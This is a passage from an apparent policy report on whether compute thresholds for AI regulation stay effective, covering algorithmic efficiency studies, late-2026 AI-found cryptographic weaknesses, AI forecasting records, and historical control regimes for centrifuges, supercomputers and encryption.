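Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances, but the share depends on how one counts. On a log scale, his figure of 10- to 50-fold for the Transformer makes up 65 to 76% of the total when combined with the 3.5-fold gain. The classification is also uncertain, because the team relied partly on published literature and did not test each advance at several sizes. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances they found were the Transformer and its derivatives, and even the Transformer fits the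 definition poorly, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a roughly sixfold gain at only 10^15 FLOP.

Davidson doubts that the bottleneck is severe, because researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and because progress has not slowed even though few groups can run the largest ones. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of top chips. That is enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains, and far more than an independent researcher can afford.

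*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used to develop 36 innovations in the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 250,000 times less than the EU's threshold, and trained every model on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute to develop, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

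Barnett estimates that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or under one equal to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his method gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer, and it leaves out failed experiments, later confirmation at scale and anything that closed companies kept secret. The compute behind the more demanding innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and caps around that level might slow research more.

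The two studies are compatible if a method can take little compute to invent but a lot to confirm, as the Transformer did. AI systems could make invention even easier by proposing thousands of ideas. They can check a mathematical proof by computer in the same way at any scale, but finding out whether a training method keeps its advantage at 10^26 FLOP requires large experiments.

### Google DeepMind's account of its own research

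AI companies hold the best evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior figure at the lab, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

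Both statements can be true, because if new ideas become harder to find, a lab needs more research effort each year to maintain its pace, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. The October finding doesn't measure r either, because the model assumes that AI does all the research. Outsiders can't check either statement, since they don't see the index or the code changes.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosures

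On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

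According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They don't affect America's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist attack by quantum computers. The companies still moved up their switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The public had received its first official warning three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. On the same day, the NSA and two other bodies announced that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The messages were compatible, because an adversary can store secret data now and decrypt it years later, but they confused people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi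 and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger while Bitcoin plunged and security companies' shares soared.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, as writing that his company had been briefed but could not share the details. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used systems.

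The best indication of how long the public waited is a later news report, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). According to the *New York Times* sources it cites, Anthropic had known of a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography since at least October, and OpenAI replicated it in November. If so, at least a month passed before the NSA's warning.

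### What outsiders could have observed

Public evidence did suggest that AI might soon find such a weakness. As Willison noted, Anthropic had reported in the summer that its Mythos Preview model found cryptographic weaknesses for about $100,000. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) lists some later signs. An Anthropic engineer had used Claude, the company's AI model, to coordinate computing capacity for factoring a 270-digit number, though without a new algorithm. Google DeepMind researchers had reported that human-supervised AI agents found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems.

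Evidence about what had been discovered was much less reliable. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that AI companies had one or more "bombshells" in code-breaking, but he was far less confident about what they were. The story soon became a rumour about a factoring breakthrough, which would threaten RSA, but the *New York Times* later described a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography.

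Other clues concerned a different discovery. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026) describes a closed meeting at MIT in November and a cryptic post by an Anthropic researcher that fuelled the rumours. The meeting was about Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, and the company published that work on 30 November. According to the joint statement, the newly found weaknesses are unrelated to that work. Someone who followed these clues could have correctly concluded that Anthropic had an unpublished result but prepared for the wrong discovery.

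Others dismissed the rumours. On 1 December, Recht called them irresponsible in *Cryptopocalypse* (2026) and argued that quantum computers, the long-feared threat to RSA, still did not exist. The NSA issued its warning the next day. That warning was a much stronger signal than the rumours, partly because it was unusual. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called it "quite rare" (quoted in Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

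A secret training method would probably give outsiders less warning than this. Cryptographers have an established practice of reporting flaws, and replacement standards already existed in this case. But a company that finds a much cheaper way to train models has a commercial reason to keep it secret. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that every frontier company regularly finds efficiency gains, often about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. Five 1.2-fold gains, two twofold gains and one tenfold gain would multiply to about 100-fold if they did not overlap. Outsiders might notice only that a model was surprisingly good or cheap, and without knowing its training compute they couldn't tell whether a new method or more chips explained it.

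Secrecy can also keep a compute threshold effective for a while, as long as only the largest developers have the method. OpenAI reportedly replicated Anthropic's discovery within a month or two, which suggests that a secret may not stay with one company for long. A government that hears about a method privately could revise its rules before the method spreads, but a government that relies on public evidence may not learn of it until others are already using it.

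## The record of AI forecasters

Forecasters mostly work from the same public evidence as regulators, so their record gives some idea of how much warning that evidence gives. Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical predictions about AI and scored them against what happened. Nearly all the questions are about how high a test score or a company's revenue will be by a certain date, and very few are about whether the methods behind those numbers will change.

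### Two contests that underestimated AI

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned an early forecasting contest through the prediction platform Hypermind. Entrants predicted AI's best results over the next four years on four benchmarks: MATH (hard math problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), a video-recognition test, and a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

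The first results came due in June 2022, when the best MATH score was 50.3%, far above what most forecasters had thought likely. One participant explained in a comment on Steinhardt's review, *AI Forecasting One Year In*, that Hypermind's website had limited how wide a range people could enter. The participant thought 50.3% would very likely have been above their own 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also underestimated progress, and he registered his own MATH and MMLU forecasts for the following year. When he scored that round in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he found that the experts had done fairly well, the opposite of his impression a year earlier.

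The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought together 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI then achieved, from FRI's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

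| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but even they considered three of the four outcomes unlikely. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both greatly overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters thought such hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, experts thought $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. So a regulator can't correct for bias by assuming that forecasters always underestimate new technology.

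Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. FRI points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen. The comparison covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show whether extending the trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

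### The 2025 survey and the expert panel

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest project asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants, most of whom came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. The participants were fairly junior and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

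| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
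| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecasts were about right on the benchmarks, except for a large miss on Cybench. Some participants had expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The forecasts failed most clearly on revenue. The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year from a corrected base of about $6.4 billion, while many participants had assumed it would double or triple. Some participants gave ranges they believed had an 80% chance of including the answer. These ranges included it 70 to 87% of the time on the benchmarks, but only 58% of the time on revenue.

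FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a human expert) that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open, which was already most of the increase the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

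Strong forecasters have had the same trouble this year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that her forecast of the time horizon at 50% success looked clearly too low by early March.

Public figures, by contrast, often overestimate the speed of AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Because the site selects predictions for their prominence, its count is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

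The average LEAP expert thought that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* misreported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. FRI revised its own launch post after readers objected to a similar confusion, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

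### Errors about speed and errors about kind

Participants in the revenue forecast correctly expected AI companies' sales to grow but underestimated how fast. An official can allow for this kind of mistake by reviewing a rule more often or adding a margin. Forecasters can also fail to anticipate how progress will happen, because they ruled out the route it took or never considered it. This mistake is more serious for a compute threshold, because the official may be measuring the wrong thing.

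Mistakes about pace and mistakes about method are hard to separate in the scored record, because when forecasters predict a number by a date, either mistake shows up as a forecast that was too low. The MATH forecasts from 2021 may be an example. Another commenter on Steinhardt's review recalled that the only results available at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without chain-of-thought reasoning or sampling many answers to find the most consistent one. If those techniques produced much of the later gain, the apparent mistake about pace was partly a mistake about method.

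In a clearer case, participants in the 2025 survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. A model would meet the company's definition of high risk if it could enable an expert to develop a new type of threat, or give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Many participants argued that the first would be hard, and apparently they were right. But they also doubted the second, which did happen, so the median forecast of 30% was too low. A related question on persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

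People can also wrongly expect that progress requires something new. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville recalls doubting in 2025 that language models were the right tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge. A year later, after the models had solved important open problems in mathematics, he withdrew the objection.

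In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize for each. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and Aigazine reports 20% by 2030. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. The panel also disagreed about whether current architectures would be enough, according to FRI's *Wave 2* (2025).

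In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The experts who expected a wait of decades were wrong about speed. This result alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The proof doesn't show how the model works, so it can't be used to judge whether those who thought it would take a new architecture were also wrong.

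In later waves, LEAP still mostly treats the future of AI as a question of pace. In June and July 2026, it asked for forecasts under different speeds of AI progress. The median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, according to FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A regulator would also need to know whether the progress came from larger training runs or from a method that needs less compute.

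### Forecasts about the Transformer

A few forecasts concern architecture. In July 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether designs derived from the Transformer would still lead language modelling in December 2025. The combined estimate of 66 forecasters reached 94%. They appear to have been right, since in June 2026 the newsletter TheSequence, in *Transformers or Not?* (2026), still called the Transformer "the reference architecture for serious AI". The newsletter attributes the Transformer's success to how smoothly it improves with more data and compute.

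Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. A Metaculus question for the same date refers to "transformer models" instead, and its estimate rose from 72% to 90% and then 98%.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were much less sure. In *Is attention all you need?*, a market that copies the wager, they put the chance at 56% and later at 64%. The wager is worded more loosely than the Metaculus question, which should make a yes more likely. Some of the gap may be due to timing, because both estimates were rising. The Metaculus figure also comes from only 19 people, and the Manifold traders had reason to worry about how the result would be judged.

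Their difficulty was the word "Transformer-like". A Transformer relies on attention, comparing each token with the others to decide which matter. Rival designs such as Mamba carry forward a running summary of the text. One Manifold trader asked how the market would treat Jamba, a hybrid of the two. A strict judge could say that a model with mostly Mamba-style layers is no longer a Transformer, while a lenient one could count any model with some attention as Transformer-like. The most lenient could also count Mamba, because its running summary is mathematically close to a simplified form of attention.

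In another market, ten traders had put the chance that the most capable public multimodal model at the end of 2027 will use a transformer-like architecture at 63%. To try to avoid this problem, the market's creator listed the parts a model must have, starting with attention, and the modifications it may have. The creator alone still decides which model is the most capable. If hybrids become common, forecasters answering any of these questions will be predicting the judge's definition as much as the technology.

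Even with a perfect definition, a forecast about architectures would not tell a regulator whether compute thresholds will keep working. DeepSeek's R1 is a Transformer, so the 94% forecast could be correct and still give no warning of reasoning models. A new architecture might also take over because it costs less to run on long documents, but if it needed as much training compute as before, the thresholds would work as well as they did under the Transformer. It would be more useful to forecast how little training compute someone will need to match a named reference model.

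### Whether AI needs a new paradigm

Researchers who disagree about architecture usually disagree about how far current methods can go. In a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, sort expert views into three archetypes. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the RAND team checked and revised it.)

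"Scaling maximalists" expect larger versions of current systems, along with AI-assisted research, to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. They think better algorithms help, but that most progress comes from more compute. Amodei is RAND's main example. In January 2026 he predicted that within one or two years models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields.

"Paradigm shift advocates" think that deep learning is a sound foundation but that scaling it will not be enough to reach AGI. Some expect targeted changes to the architecture and put AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s. More sceptical advocates, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, think a more radical departure will be needed and put AGI in the 2050s or later.

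In 2022 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, set out one of the most detailed versions of this view. He argues that models that generate text one token at a time lack an internal model of the world, sensory grounding and the ability to plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns from observation by predicting abstract representations instead of the next token. In 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

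RAND's third group, the "economic skeptics", doubt that AGI would quickly transform the economy, whenever it arrives. This view is compatible with either of the others. It matters less for compute thresholds, because a model can be dangerous before most businesses have adopted it.

Supporters of scaling argue that scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude and that the resulting systems are competent across a wide range of subjects. Skeptics reply that models have failed on problems unlike their training data and reasoned inconsistently over many steps. High-quality public text may also run out between 2026 and 2032, although developers can generate some of their own. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores won't show which side is right. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence would come from models that cost $10 billion or more to train. If these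 did well on tasks that were truly new to them, the case for scaling would be stronger.

The most pessimistic argument against scaling is that current models can't invent the architecture that would replace them, because that takes conceptual leaps they can't reliably make. AI's mathematical results in late 2026 are evidence against this, since solving famous open problems also takes new ideas. But they don't refute it, because confirming that a new architecture works, unlike checking a proof, takes large training runs.

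A regulator should be careful about inferring from either position whether compute thresholds will keep working. LeCun argues that there are things language models can't do. Byrnes expects their replacement to need little compute to train, but LeCun's argument doesn't imply this. Even if scaling maximalists are right about AGI, the thresholds could fail if someone found a way to train the same kind of model with less compute.

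Long-range forecasts can't show which side is right, because none can be checked yet and the answers depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Asked in the same survey about the full automation of labour, they gave a median of 2116. LEAP's median expert now gives 2050 for AGI as LEAP defines it, assuming it arrives this century.

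### Why success with trends says little about breaks

The 2025 survey's best forecast appears to be for FrontierMath, with a median of 40% against a result of 40.7%, but much of that success came from seeing scores jump and then estimating how far the new trend would go. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was running, and the best known score rose from 2% to about 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of 413 participants answered after the announcement. Their median was about 10% too high, while the median among those who answered earlier was about 30% below the final result. Extrapolating from a jump is a useful skill, but it doesn't help an official who needs to know about the jump in advance.

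Extending a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the method cannot predict discontinuities, whether breakthroughs or plateaus. It can still do well for years, because most years have no discontinuity. Forecasters who agree about next year's trend can also disagree widely about what comes later. In the 2025 survey, participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. FRI likewise found that accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks.

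Forecasters' scores are misleading when the events are rare. Suppose a type of breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each year. One forecaster correctly says 5% every year, and another, who trusts the trend, says 1%. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

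| | Forecast of 5% | Forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Score in a year without a breakthrough | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| Score in a year with one | 0.9025 | 0.9801 |

The second forecaster is ahead until the first breakthrough occurs. The chance of ten years without one is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so after a decade the second forecaster will probably have the better record despite giving the wrong probability. It takes 14 years for the accurate forecaster to become more likely to be ahead.

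General evidence of forecasting skill doesn't remove this problem. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions in which crowds were generally well calibrated but biased in some highly consequential areas. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters' success carries over to less conventional questions.

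Scoring forecasts of many possible breakthroughs at once would produce evidence faster, provided that the breakthroughs were reasonably independent. If a hundred of them each had a 5% chance of happening in a given year, about five should happen each year, enough to tell the two forecasters apart fairly soon. AI has had far fewer than that. The Transformer and reasoning models are the clearest cases of the past decade, and two events are too few to show who is good at predicting the next one.

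## Control regimes overtaken by technology: centrifuges, supercomputers and ciphers

Two changes of method in a decade are too few to show how such changes usually go, but governments have also tried to control earlier technologies through a scarce technical input. The United States and its allies did this with uranium enrichment after 1945, with supercomputers during and after the Cold War, and with encryption in the 1990s. Each time, the input became less scarce, and experts noticed years before governments fully adjusted the rules.

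### Uranium enrichment and the gas centrifuge

A uranium bomb typically needs uranium that is about 90% uranium-235, a slightly lighter form of the metal that makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium. After the Second World War, the main way to separate it was gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers that let the lighter molecules through slightly more often. According to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in Physics Today (2008), each stage raises the ratio of light to heavy uranium by at most 0.4% (a separation factor of 1.004). The ratio has to rise about 1,240-fold to reach 90%, which takes at least 1,800 stages.

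The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was therefore enormous. At its wartime peak it employed about 12,000 people and covered 44 acres under a single roof, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes these figures from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT. A country could hardly hide a plant like that. International inspections rest on a similar assumption, that inspectors will notice misuse early enough for other governments to stop it.

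A gas centrifuge spins the gas in a cylinder so fast that the heavier molecules crowd towards the wall. Its separation factor is 1.2 to 1.5, and at 1.2 the same 1,240-fold increase takes only about 40 stages. According to Physics Today, a diffusion plant needs 10,000 watts per square metre, while a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160, roughly as much as a food-service building, so infrared cameras can't pick it out. It also leaks so little gas that inspectors can't detect it from more than a few kilometres away, and they must already know where to look. Because the plant holds very little gas at any time, its owner can switch from making reactor fuel to making bomb material within days.

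The gas centrifuge took decades to develop. Physicists proposed using centrifuges to separate isotopes in 1919, and Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia first made the method work, with chlorine, in 1934. The Manhattan Project tried it and gave up because the machines kept breaking down. The Soviet Union then put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on it, including Gernot Zippe, who helped develop a short, simple machine that ran reliably. After his release in 1956, American officials persuaded him to repeat the work in Virginia.

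American intelligence had some early information. A returning prisoner of war described the Soviet project to the CIA and named Zippe, but he also reported a colleague's opinion that nobody would ever use centrifuges on an industrial scale. By 1960 the picture was much clearer. In February the contractor Union Carbide told the US Atomic Energy Commission that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few bombs. A collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive (2012) gives the contractor's estimates of how long this would take:

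| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with help | Not possible alone | 9 years, with advisers and imports |

These studies were right that a small secret plant was feasible, but the estimates were a poor guide to timing. Iran received its first blueprints and parts in 1987 and tested its first complete set of 164 connected centrifuges in 2006. Those 19 years included diplomacy and interruptions, and Iran kept the programme secret for the first 15.

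Officials acted quickly on the warning. The United States had already blocked a German sale of centrifuges to Brazil in 1954, and in 1960 and 1961 it agreed with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify the technology. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how little confidence anyone had in secrecy. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wondered whether keeping the secret might be almost impossible, but thought it "worth trying". British experts pointed out that enough research was already public for someone to build an inefficient centrifuge that could still make bomb material. Leaks from the negotiations put the technology on the front page of the *New York Times*.

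Secrecy did keep the group small. As late as 1966, only 495 Americans had clearance to see centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. But in the mid-1970s a single insider, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, copied designs from the European centrifuge programme he worked for. Pakistan used them to make the material for its bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

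Theft may not have been necessary. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, from the history of 20 countries, that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counts 14 countries that managed it with few people and modest technology. The centrifuge had barely changed, but ordinary engineering had improved enough to build it. Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, though he adds in MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not.

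Nothing has fully replaced the old controls. Wood and his co-authors were still proposing repairs in 2008, almost half a century after the Union Carbide report. They wanted inspectors to start tracking uranium gas at the factories that make it, and they wanted enriched uranium stored away from the plant in a form that a centrifuge can't use. They conceded that a large plant could still make a bomb quickly from unenriched uranium, and that a country could produce the gas in secret. They said the delay occurred because inspections seemed adequate while only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had centrifuges.

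Kemp's answer is to focus on why states want nuclear weapons. Most countries that could build them have not, which he attributes mainly to their security and trade ties and to the stigma of nuclear weapons.

### American export limits on computers

Until the 1990s there were few supercomputers, and American firms made almost all of them. The United States required a licence to export one, because a foreign military could use it to design weapons or break codes. The rule measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, whereas AI laws count the total operations used to train a model.

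*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the limit changed. From 1996 it varied by destination, and the later rows here apply to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Date | Licence required above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
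| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling every year, but it still did not keep pace with what people could build. Microprocessors, the mass-produced chips in ordinary computers, were improving quickly, and engineers had learned to connect many of them into a cluster that worked on one problem. By May 1999 someone had built a cluster of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit the government set more than a year later. By 2004 a new desktop computer typically ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so some would have needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit.

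As early as 1991, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete, although the main panel did not adopt that as a finding. In 1995 Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart concluded in *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, that the government could no longer control computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and would be unable to control those of 7,000 by 1997. They also identified clustering as a growing threat to the whole system of controls.

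Their method is useful to anyone who writes such a rule. They listed the premises behind the export controls, then checked whether each still held. A 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, gives three premises. There must be important military problems that a country can't solve well without such computers, there must be hostile countries able to work on those problems, and the machines must have features that make control possible. If any premise fails at a given speed, a limit at that speed serves no purpose.

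The government raised its limits in 1996, largely because of the 1995 study. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), later found in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) that the study had no empirical support for calling these machines uncontrollable. Countries such as China could not easily buy fast computers elsewhere, because the other main suppliers had similar controls. No one in government had produced evidence that a buyer had secretly upgraded an exported machine.

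Two years later the auditors themselves concluded that the system did not work. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) cites the 70,000-MTOPS clusters and includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. Government and industry experts told the auditors that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" measure that didn't account for new processor designs or clustering. The 1998 criticism of the study's evidence was fair, but the study was right about where the technology was going, and regulators who waited for good evidence of evasion would have acted only after the rule had failed.

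At least for a while, a cluster was less useful than a supercomputer with the same theoretical speed in MTOPS. Officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that a home-made cluster was much harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand what a manufacturer's software normally did.

In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced the measure with "adjusted peak performance", which is better at separating custom-built supercomputers from commercial machines, but the rule still set a limit on speed. None of the three replacements an advisory committee had examined by 2000 solved the clustering problem, and one think tank had concluded that no measure would.

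The law caused part of the delay. In 1997 Congress required the president to justify every change in a written report and to wait six months before some changes took effect. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful measure existed, but the statute required him to keep them. The House rejected a repeal in 2003 by ten votes.

Officials could also overestimate the pace of change. They raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 because the computer industry expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips to become widely available. The auditors found that this "has not materialized", IT World Canada reported. Of ten companies they surveyed, only Unisys had such a server.

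An even more serious problem was that officials based each limit on what they could still control rather than on what was dangerous. An Energy Department study in 1998 found that India and Pakistan might make good use of computers of only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because their recent nuclear tests had given them useful data. Two years later they could buy machines several times faster without a licence. When the measure changed in 2006, 28 of the 29 computers that the government had licensed under strict conditions since 2002 became free to export, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Raising an AI threshold because too many companies had crossed it would likewise leave the danger unchanged.

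### Encryption and key length

American controls on encryption depended on who could afford enough computing power to break a code. In the 1990s a company could generally export encryption software freely only if its keys, the secret numbers that unlock messages, were short. The usual limit was 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. A computer testing a million keys a second needs about 13 days to try them all. The limit made sense if American intelligence agencies could afford such searches and criminals or foreign companies could not.

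Cheaper computers removed that difference. In August 1995 the French student Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations, mostly in their idle time, to find a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. The government allowed general exports at 56 bits that year, and in January 2000 it dropped the limit for most commercial products, subject to a review before export. Some software kept supporting the weak export keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit them.

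The export limit for RSA, which works differently, was 512 bits. RSA relies on large numbers that are easy to make by multiplying two primes but very hard to factor, or split back into those primes. In 1977 its inventors published a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, in *Scientific American* and offered $100 to anyone who could factor it. They said this would take 40 quadrillion years, according to Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered*. A team that included Arjen Lenstra of the research company Bellcore factored it 17 years later, in April 1994, with about 600 volunteers lending computing time over eight months.

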